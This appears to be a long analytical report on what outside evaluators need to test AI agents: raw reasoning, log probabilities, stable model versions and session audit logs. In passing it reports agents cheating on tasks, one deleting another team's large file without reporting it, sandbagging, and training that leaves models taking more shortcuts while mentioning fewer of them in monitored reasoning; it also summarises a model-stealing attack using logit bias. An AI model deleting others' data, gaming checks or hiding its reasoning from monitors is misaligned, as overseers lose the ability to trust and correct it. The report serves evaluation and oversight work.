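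Agents differ widely in how often they take improper shortcuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the company Gray Swan, which ran leading models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which an evaluator who checked only the free space would have counted as a success.

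### Shortcuts that the text leaves out

All of this depends on the model writing down what it is doing. Neither Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models nor Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so reliably.

Training can make such omissions more common. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on this. To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google's researchers analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. They compared the model's solutions and the words in its reasoning at the start and end of training.

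Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. Meanwhile, signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen slightly, from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would therefore account for the whole net increase in cheating.

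In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. A large production model might respond more strongly or more weakly.

The figures also affect how far an evaluator can trust a record that looks clean. Suppose an agent uses an improper shortcut in 20 of 100 tests, and a reader catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions. If the reasoning omits 11.2% of shortcuts, about two will remain among the 82 records that look clean. If it omits 36.4%, about seven will remain among 87. The reader still does far better than someone who sees only the answers and misses all 20. An evaluator has to measure the omission rate on the model in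 question to know which figure applies. An outsider would need the raw reasoning text to do that, and tasks on which cheating leaves some other trace.

A model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, according to CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. Such a model might be able to keep an incriminating plan out of its reasoning, although the benchmark doesn't show that it ever would. Evaluators will keep inventing tests like this one, and without the raw reasoning text they must rely on the provider to run them.

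### The providers' reasons

OpenAI decided in 2024 to hide its models' reasoning text from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that text. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company must not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things that OpenAI does not want users to see, so it hides the text.

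Google's analysis supports the first half of that argument, since a model whose reasoning came under pressure in training wrote less about its shortcuts and took more of them. But a provider can keep the reasoning out of training and still show it to people afterwards. OpenAI's step from "do not train it" to "do not show it" relies on the prediction that a provider whose customers can read embarrassing reasoning will eventually train the model to stop writing it. This prediction is plausible, but Google's analysis did not test it.

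OpenAI did not specify the competitive risk, but an obvious one is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Raw reasoning is useful for this because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic says only that summaries prevent "misuse", without naming distillation.

That gives providers a serious commercial reason to hide the text, but hiding it is only a partial defence because rivals can still train on answers and summaries, or trick models into revealing more. Hiding the text may at least make copying slower or more expensive.

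### Whether the reasons apply to vetted evaluators

Most of these reasons do not apply when the reader is an evaluator the provider has vetted. User experience is not a concern for someone whose job is to read alarming text. The monitoring argument does not apply either, as long as the provider keeps the evaluator's findings from being used to penalize the model's reasoning.

Distillation remains a risk, but providers can manage it by capping the number of transcripts they share. An evaluator might need a few thousand, while a rival wants as much text as it can get. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and a record of every file opened. They also warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally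 carry knowledge from one to another, which is harder to control. That could justify screening evaluators for conflicts of interest, and perhaps keeping some transcripts on the provider's premises.

Their own classification also suggests that raw reasoning is among the less sensitive things an evaluator can ask for. They list it as an occasional part of black-box access, below log probabilities and activations, and note that some recent outside evaluations had it. OpenAI has also accepted the principle of sharing raw reasoning with outside evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that lets screened staff read it, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions.

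The bank has a weaker claim to the full reasoning text. A provider with many customers can't easily tell a bank's safety test from a rival collecting training data, especially if the rival uses a front company. Still, banks are identifiable businesses that can sign contracts and accept volume limits, and OpenAI already verifies some organisations before showing them even a summary. Anthropic used to allow for exceptions by letting customers ask its sales team for the full text.

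## Withdrawn log probabilities and sampling settings

A tester who can't read a model's reasoning may still be able to use log probabilities to see how likely the model was to choose other words. Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses its words. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google offered log probabilities on their best models. As of late 2026, the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer support custom sampling settings, and log probabilities are available mainly on cheaper or older models.

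### From scores to words

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature setting is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks the bank's agent for a customer's address, and only three tokens could begin the reply. The third, "14", is the house number.

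| First token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 1 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5 | 98.2% | 87.6% | 69.0% |
| "Please" | 3 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 25.4% |
| "14" | 0 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the leak almost ten times as common, which helps a tester find it but not measure how often customers would see it. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks "Sorry", so the test is easier to repeat but never reveals the leak. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that replies can vary slightly even at zero, and that fixing the seed (the starting number for the random draws) does not guarantee identical replies. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, "14" would never appear. Top-k instead keeps a fixed number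 of the most likely tokens.

Log probabilities let the tester read the 0.6% from a single call, without sampling error. If a model has a 30% chance of answering "yes" to a question, an estimate from 100 replies will typically be off by four or five percentage points.

The bank could also check calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It might ask the model whether each of several thousand past payments was fraudulent, then pick out those where the model gave "yes" a probability of about 90%. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of those payments were fraudulent. Charnock and colleagues add that access to sampling controls would help outsiders interpret and check the results that developers publish.

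### What the scores gave away

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that these features could also expose part of the model itself. A model calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of internal values by a large matrix, its final layer. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, while the open LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 internal values. Anyone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list, known as the model's width, and reconstruct the matrix up to a mathematical transformation.

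OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also offered logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, which developers use to control a reply's format or wording. Researchers could combine the two to recover the scores that the API did not show. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

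Carlini and colleagues obtained only one layer, saw no obvious way to reach the others, and knew of no immediate practical consequence of having that layer. They warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The defences suggested in the paper include removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores, limiting the number of biased queries, and refusing requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together.

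OpenAI had already withdrawn a different combination in 2023, one that let customers submit their own text and read the log probability of every token in it. Those log probabilities made it easy for testers to find out how likely a model was to write a particular harmful reply.

### What the leading models accept

The table relies mainly on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and the migration guides from Google and Google Cloud.

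| Models | Temperature and top-p | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Customers must omit them; some values cause an error | The guide does not mention them |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The API ignores them | Missing, according to a developer |
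| Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon | Google tells customers to remove them | The guide does not mention them |

Most of these restrictions on sampling settings are recent. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejected custom values, as a developer complained in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. Google's API began to ignore custom values with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, and Google announced that month that later Gemini generations would return an error. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, fixes temperature and top-p on its hosted Kimi K2.6.

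Google has supported log probabilities inconsistently. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reported that the API refused further requests for them after three calls in a day. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 as an official feature of Google's cloud service. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, they worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began returning errors. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer reported still being able to get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

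An ignored setting is worse for a tester than a rejected one, because no error reveals the problem. If the bank runs its weekly tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the temperature set to zero, the model still answers at its normal level of randomness. The bank might mistake chance differences between weeks for changes in the model. Intermediaries can cause the same problem. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that sampling settings for that model "will be ignored".

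Anthropic and Google have also stopped customers from writing the beginning of a model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both return an error when a customer tries it. The restriction blocks one of the three best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing experiment.

### The cost of counting failures

Without log probabilities, the bank has to run conversations and count the leaks. To rule out a leak rate above *p* with 95% confidence, it needs about 3/*p* conversations with no leaks (3 is approximately −ln 0.05). For a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 conversations. If there is exactly one leak, the bank needs about 4.7/*p*, or 47,000.

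OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A conversation with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, would cost seven cents. A bank can afford 30,000 of these, which would cost $2,100, or half that through OpenAI's batch service. But ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million conversations and cost $210,000 at the standard price. Long agent tasks are also expensive. At 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens per run, 30,000 runs would cost $60,000 before discounts.

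Someone also has to check the replies. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, the bank will have about 30 false alarms to review by hand. The result also holds only for the mix of requests in the test, so finding no unsafe replies to polite strangers would be weak evidence of how the AI responds to determined con artists.

### What one reply's probability can show

Where log probabilities are available, the tester can replace some of this counting by multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the reply "14 Elm Road" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the probability of the whole reply is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The tester can find this in a few calls if the API accepts the beginning of a reply and returns the probability of a next token that the tester chooses. An API that lists only the five most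 likely tokens may omit the one the tester needs.

A high probability for one wording of the leak proves that there is a danger. However, the true leak rate is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that gives the address away, so any one wording gives only a lower bound. If 50 wordings each had a probability of one in 10,000, the agent would leak the address about once in 200 conversations, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence of safety.

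The simple calculation fails when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on that reasoning. Suppose that in one conversation in 1,000 the model's reasoning wrongly identifies the stranger as the customer, and the model then gives the address 90% of the time. In all other conversations the chance is one in a billion. The overall leak rate is about one in 1,100, but 999 calls out of 1,000 would show a probability of one in a billion. To estimate the overall rate, the tester has to go back to sampling and average the probability over many different pieces of reasoning.

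The calculation works if reasoning is turned off, as OpenAI allows on some models, but it then tests a different system from the one the bank uses, unless the bank's agent also runs without reasoning. Testers of reasoning models have therefore lost less from the withdrawal of log probabilities than one might expect from the one-call shortcut. Log probabilities would still be useful for calibration and for questions with short, fixed answers.

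### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

Other methods use probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. A larger set of queries tends to include a worse one, and in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, researchers found that the probability of a harmful reply to the worst query rises predictably with the number of queries. By extending that trend, they could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the query volume they had tested. These failures included helping users make dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power.

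This is a much better use of a limited budget than waiting for a failure, but the bank would need a reasonable estimate for each query. Sampling 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 queries would take a million conversations and cost $70,000 at the prices above. Log probabilities could make this much cheaper when the harmful reply is short and fixed. The forecast also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and attackers might deliberately send ones that don't.

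*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two ways to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, while the other method fits a probability distribution to the model's scores and extrapolates from it. Both outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the models were small, and the method requires a formal description of the inputs, which a bank can't write for everything its customers might type.

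### Security and vetted testers

The extraction research gives providers a good reason not to offer logit bias and log probabilities together to anonymous customers, but a weaker reason to withhold log probabilities from everyone. Every version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues needed logit bias, and some worked without log probabilities, though having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. A provider could therefore return log probabilities and refuse logit bias. However, the researchers warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak the same information over many queries. Log probabilities could also make distillation easier, since they show how likely alternative tokens were as well as which token was chosen.

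Google gives a different reason for removing sampling settings. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on difficult reasoning tasks. That is a sensible reason to choose a good default, and ordinary customers may lose little if they can't change it. A fixed temperature would at least give the bank's tests the same setting as its live agent. But a vetted tester who wants to raise the temperature to look for rare failures can accept worse answers. Google suggests using a system instruction with explicit rules instead, which may make replies more consistent but also changes the behaviour under test.

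Vetted testers need far fewer queries than an attacker. Carlini and colleagues used up to two million queries to find the width of the smallest model they attacked, while a tester could learn a good deal from 30,000. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could use log probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, but think their suggested protections, such as confidentiality agreements, can probably manage the risk. A provider that wanted to reveal less could let testers submit a complete reply and return only its total probability, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The tester would learn whether the probability of a leak was closer to one in 1,000 or one in a million without seeing the probabilities of individual tokens.

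## Models that change behind the same name

Even if the bank measures a leak rate precisely, the result applies only to one model served in one way. The model is a checkpoint, a version saved at one moment in its training. The serving setup consists of the software and chips that run the model, the system prompt, the filters, and the rules that decide which server or model handles a request. If the bank tests its agent in March and the vendor changes the checkpoint or any part of the setup in April, the March result may no longer hold, even though the model's name in the bank's code is the same.

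### What can change without the customer's action

OpenAI sells many models under two names. A dated name such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one checkpoint, and developers who use it are "pinning" the model. The undated gpt-5-mini is an alias, which a provider can point at a newer version. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether this alias would outlive the dated version and, if so, which model it would refer to. OpenAI plans to retire both on 11 December 2026, according to its list of retirements. A cloud host may also move customers to a newer version itself. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments for three weeks before it retired them in March 2026.

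Some products, such as HubSpot's Breeze, choose the model for the customer and may later switch to a different one. A host can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. This often does little harm, but it can lower accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 8-bit versions of models with the originals. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored the same as before.

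*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates the effect of serving software by running five open models on several serving programs in an otherwise fixed environment. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that the software can change a model's output even when the weights and settings are identical.

A new system prompt or safety filter can change a model's behaviour overnight. Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of the version of Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A safety test run the day before an incident would have been a poor guide to Grok's behaviour during it.

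### Comparing an endpoint with the published weights

Open models offer a way to check what a host is serving, because anyone with enough computing power can run a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled replies to the same prompts from a reference copy and from commercial endpoints. They scored the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both had the same character, then calculated

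*D* = (average similarity of two endpoint replies) + (average similarity of two reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity of an endpoint reply and a reference reply)

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 30 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 24. Then *D* is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If the sources were identical, *D* would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 is more than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two piles many times and recalculate *D* each time.

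In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test caught a median of 77.4% of alterations such as compression and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, the researchers checked 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both precisions. Every Perplexity endpoint failed the test, and one of them was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

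All of Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used compression, so a pass may not rule out compressed weights. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses. A failed test also doesn't show that a model has become worse or less safe. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

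The bank can't run a reference copy of a closed model, but Gao and colleagues point out that it can use the endpoint's own earlier replies for comparison instead. If the bank saves several hundred replies in March, it can test in April whether the endpoint still writes in the same way. The test would reveal a change since March, but not whether the March model was the one the bank had paid for.

### What the newer tests catch and miss

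A host could try to save money unnoticed by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model answered 20% of requests, the test from 2024 did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because models can rarely report their own size or precision correctly and a system prompt can make them give a false name.

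Mei and colleagues designed a test for such mixtures. It scores each reply by how unlikely the genuine model would be to produce it, adjusts for the randomness setting the host seems to be using, and counts the replies that are still far too unlikely. With 200 requests, it caught a 10% mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, which varied the substitute model and the request settings. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9% of audits. On short replies, adapted versions of the 2024 test and of the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never caught a 10% mixture.

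The new test also misses some substitutions. On long replies, it detected a switch to the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer, at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of requests were diverted. On short replies, it failed to flag endpoints with 4-bit weights. The test requires the genuine model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT-6.

Other researchers monitor endpoints for any change over time, which doesn't require access to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 on open models and three on xAI's Grok 4 and Microsoft's Azure. They found none on OpenAI's own API, which is some evidence that its pinned versions stay fixed. The method can't show whether a change came from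 a new model or new hardware. When asked, two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore looked for prompts on which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, which redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A version number in a model's name therefore doesn't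 guarantee that the name will keep referring to the same model.

Providers of the leading closed models have withdrawn the log probabilities and temperature control that these cheap methods need. They also hide the reasoning, which is where the first token would appear. The 2026 method failed on two Amazon endpoints because the reasoning was hidden. The bank can still compare saved replies. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that running the 2024 test every hour would cost only $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but that test was much less sensitive to small changes than their own.

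Evaluators who buy access from unofficial resellers face a larger risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested from three of the services, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than on the official API and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety researcher could have underestimated or overestimated the official model's harmfulness.

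Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which isolates the model inside the processor and lets a customer verify which weights and software are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it and offer the verification, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Three faults at Anthropic

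A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. The details below come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, and from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Main models affected | Dates in 2025 |
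|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the most likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Willison (2025) notes an earlier report of other serving bugs that summer, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

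Anthropic's own checks did not catch the faults promptly, and the company said detailed reports from users helped it find them. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy. The plans for new evaluations suggest that the existing tests were too coarse and covered too little of the live service.

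An average can hide such a fault. Suppose a model fails 4% of a set of tests, and a faulty server doubles that to 8%. If 1% of requests reach the faulty server, the overall failure rate rises to 4.04%. Even if 16% do, it rises only to 4.64%, an increase that a test of 500 prompts couldn't distinguish from chance.

Some of the damage was visible to customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes odd characters and broken code, and by late August developers were sharing examples online. A bank that had saved its agent's replies could have searched them for stray characters and noticed an increase, but it would have had more trouble spotting answers that were merely weaker. Anthropic published the dates of two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began.

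Pinning would not have helped, because the model had not changed and the problem was in the servers. The published accounts describe lower quality and report no safety failures. But an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4's hacking skills in late August might have received some broken code and concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

### Twenty failures, then thirty

Suppose the bank runs 500 tests on its agent in March and finds 20 failures. In April, after what may have been an update, it runs 500 more and finds 30. The failure rate has risen from 4% to 6%. If the two sets of tests are independent, the standard error of the difference is

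√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. If nothing had changed, a difference of two points or more in either direction would still turn up about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.7. The agent may be slightly safer than before, or it may fail twice as often.

If the old version is still available, the bank can test both versions on the same day. It would need about 1,860 tests of each to have an 80% chance of confirming a real two-point rise. If the old version is gone, the bank has only the 500 tests from March to compare against, so the standard error of the difference can't fall below 0.9 points, however many new tests it runs. That might be just precise enough to confirm a two-point rise, but not to distinguish a one-point rise from chance.

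The bank can learn more if it used the same 500 prompts in both months and kept each result. Suppose 18 prompts failed in both months, two failed only in March and 12 failed only in April. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as two to 12 only about 1% of the time. If instead five prompts failed in both months, 15 only in March and 25 only in April, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Both cases have 20 failures in March and 30 in April.

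The bank can't tell from even a clear rise what caused it. It can rule out its own changes if it records its prompts, settings and software versions with every test. To check for changes on the vendor's side, it needs the vendor to say what changed and when, or to let it rerun the old setup.

### How long an old version stays available

Retirement policies set a deadline for that comparison. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired and lists the earliest date each active model might be retired, usually a year after release. OpenAI's main notice periods are longer, but it can shorten them for safety or compliance reasons.

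| Where the customer gets the model | Minimum notice of retirement | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platforms | 60 days | Requests fail; Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to reopen past models |
| OpenAI, generally available models | Six months | Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| OpenAI, specialised versions and image models | Three months | As above |
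| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly as little as two weeks | As above |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service | Amazon and Google set their own schedules | Dates may differ from Anthropic's |

OpenAI's recent practice doesn't always match the policy. Its own list shows three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 until they close on 14 January 2027. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, may adjust its notice periods to follow Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules. It too returns an error once a model has gone, which is safer for the bank's tests than a silent upgrade.

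Retirement also limits how long other researchers can check published results. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release, so nobody can use Anthropic's API to repeat the tests that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute ran on it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. Keeping the weights makes a later comparison possible, but only if Anthropic agrees to run them.

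OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which evaluators could use to look for hidden abilities. New customers already can't start fine-tuning jobs, and existing customers won't be able to after 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down existing fine-tuned models when it shuts down the models they are based on.

### Why providers don't keep everything running

Old models occupy chips that newer ones could use. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases. OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons in an email to developers, which one of them posted as *Deprecation notice*. Few customers would want to pay to keep dozens of old models online so that a handful of testers could compare them.

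An evaluator could run 1,860 tests with a few days' access to the stored weights, even if the model were no longer online for everyone. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity shows that continued service is also possible for a customer who will pay. Restoring the old filters, system prompt and serving software would take more work, but without them the evaluator would see only part of what had changed.

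Providers also have a good reason to make some changes without warning. If someone finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the provider should block that method the same day, even if this spoils the bank's monthly comparison. But the provider can still announce the change when it makes it. If it fears that details would help attackers, it could give the whole setup a version number and return that number with every reply.

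A provider that adjusts its servers every day would then produce a new number every day, and the bank can't repeat all its tests that often. A label showing whether each change affected the weights, the system prompt, the filters or only the serving software would help the bank decide when to retest. It would still need a small daily test, since Anthropic could not have labelled faults it had not yet noticed.

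## Agent activity logs: Claude Cowork and Microsoft 365 Copilot

To find out what its agent did with a real customer's file, the bank needs a record of that session, because tests only show how the agent behaves in tests. The bank can write this record itself if it builds the agent, but it depends largely on the vendor if it buys a finished product. Anthropic offered its office agent, Claude Cowork, to businesses for about six months before adding the agent's sessions to its compliance records, and it warned customers that the sessions were missing. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, left some file access out of the audit log, and Microsoft chose not to tell its customers.

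### How Cowork sessions entered the record

Cowork reads and writes a user's files, runs code and works with connected services such as email. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the first preview came out on 12 January 2026 for individual subscribers with Macs. By 12 February, Enterprise subscriptions included Cowork.

A company on that plan could review its staff's use of Claude through audit logs, which list events such as logins, through bulk data exports, or through the Compliance API, which supplies the company's security software with the same kind of events and the text of chats. In late March, Cowork activity appeared in none of these, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Conversation histories stayed on each user's computer, and administrators could not export them. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated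 work. However, Cowork was on by default, so a bank whose administrators missed the warning would have had sessions missing from its audit records.

For monitoring, Anthropic offered OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of software activity to a server the customer chooses, called a collector. When Cowork left preview on 9 April, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced more detailed records, covering tool calls, files the agent read or changed, and whether a person approved each action or it ran automatically. Anthropic warned in the March version of its guide that these records were no substitute for audit logging, and the current version, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, repeats the warning.

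In May, Anthropic announced 28 integrations between the Compliance API and other companies' security products. The conversation content these products could access was still limited to chats, uploaded files and projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026). A bank that bought one of them could therefore still have no Cowork transcripts in it.

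The transcripts arrived in a beta on 11 August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record for each session, with prompts, responses, tool activity, timestamps and the user's verified identity. The beta also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when it ran on a user's own machine. It left out:

- Claude Code on the web;
- Claude Code used through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers;
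- sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry.

Coverage has since grown, but all the exclusions from August remain. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labels Cowork's transcripts a beta, and Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* adds the Chrome extension, the add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software, and sessions that staff start in Slack.

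Other companies' clouds are excluded because Anthropic builds the transcript of a session on a user's computer from the requests that reach its own servers, and it installs nothing on the computer. Requests to Bedrock go to Amazon instead. Requests from ordinary Cowork sessions presumably went to Anthropic from the start, so routing doesn't explain the delay for those sessions, and the August announcement gives no reason.

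The new transcripts don't include sessions that ended before the customer's capture began, so any record of a bank's Cowork sessions from February to August is probably scattered across its employees' computers. These local sessions are also captured only if the customer has turned on the Compliance API, and Anthropic warns administrators that they can't fill gaps in the record later.

For safety evaluation, the main gain is that the bank can now study real work as well as tests. It could draw 300 sessions at random and check each for rule violations. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the sessions the API returns contain a violation.

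### Five things an audit has to establish

Even with a transcript, the bank may be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. The paper lists five dimensions on which a record must be good enough to support a verdict.

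| Dimension | The auditor's question | How a record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | It lists a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows the email going out but not an earlier attempt that a filter blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply with the rule? | It has no field for approvals |
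| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator could edit it without leaving a trace |

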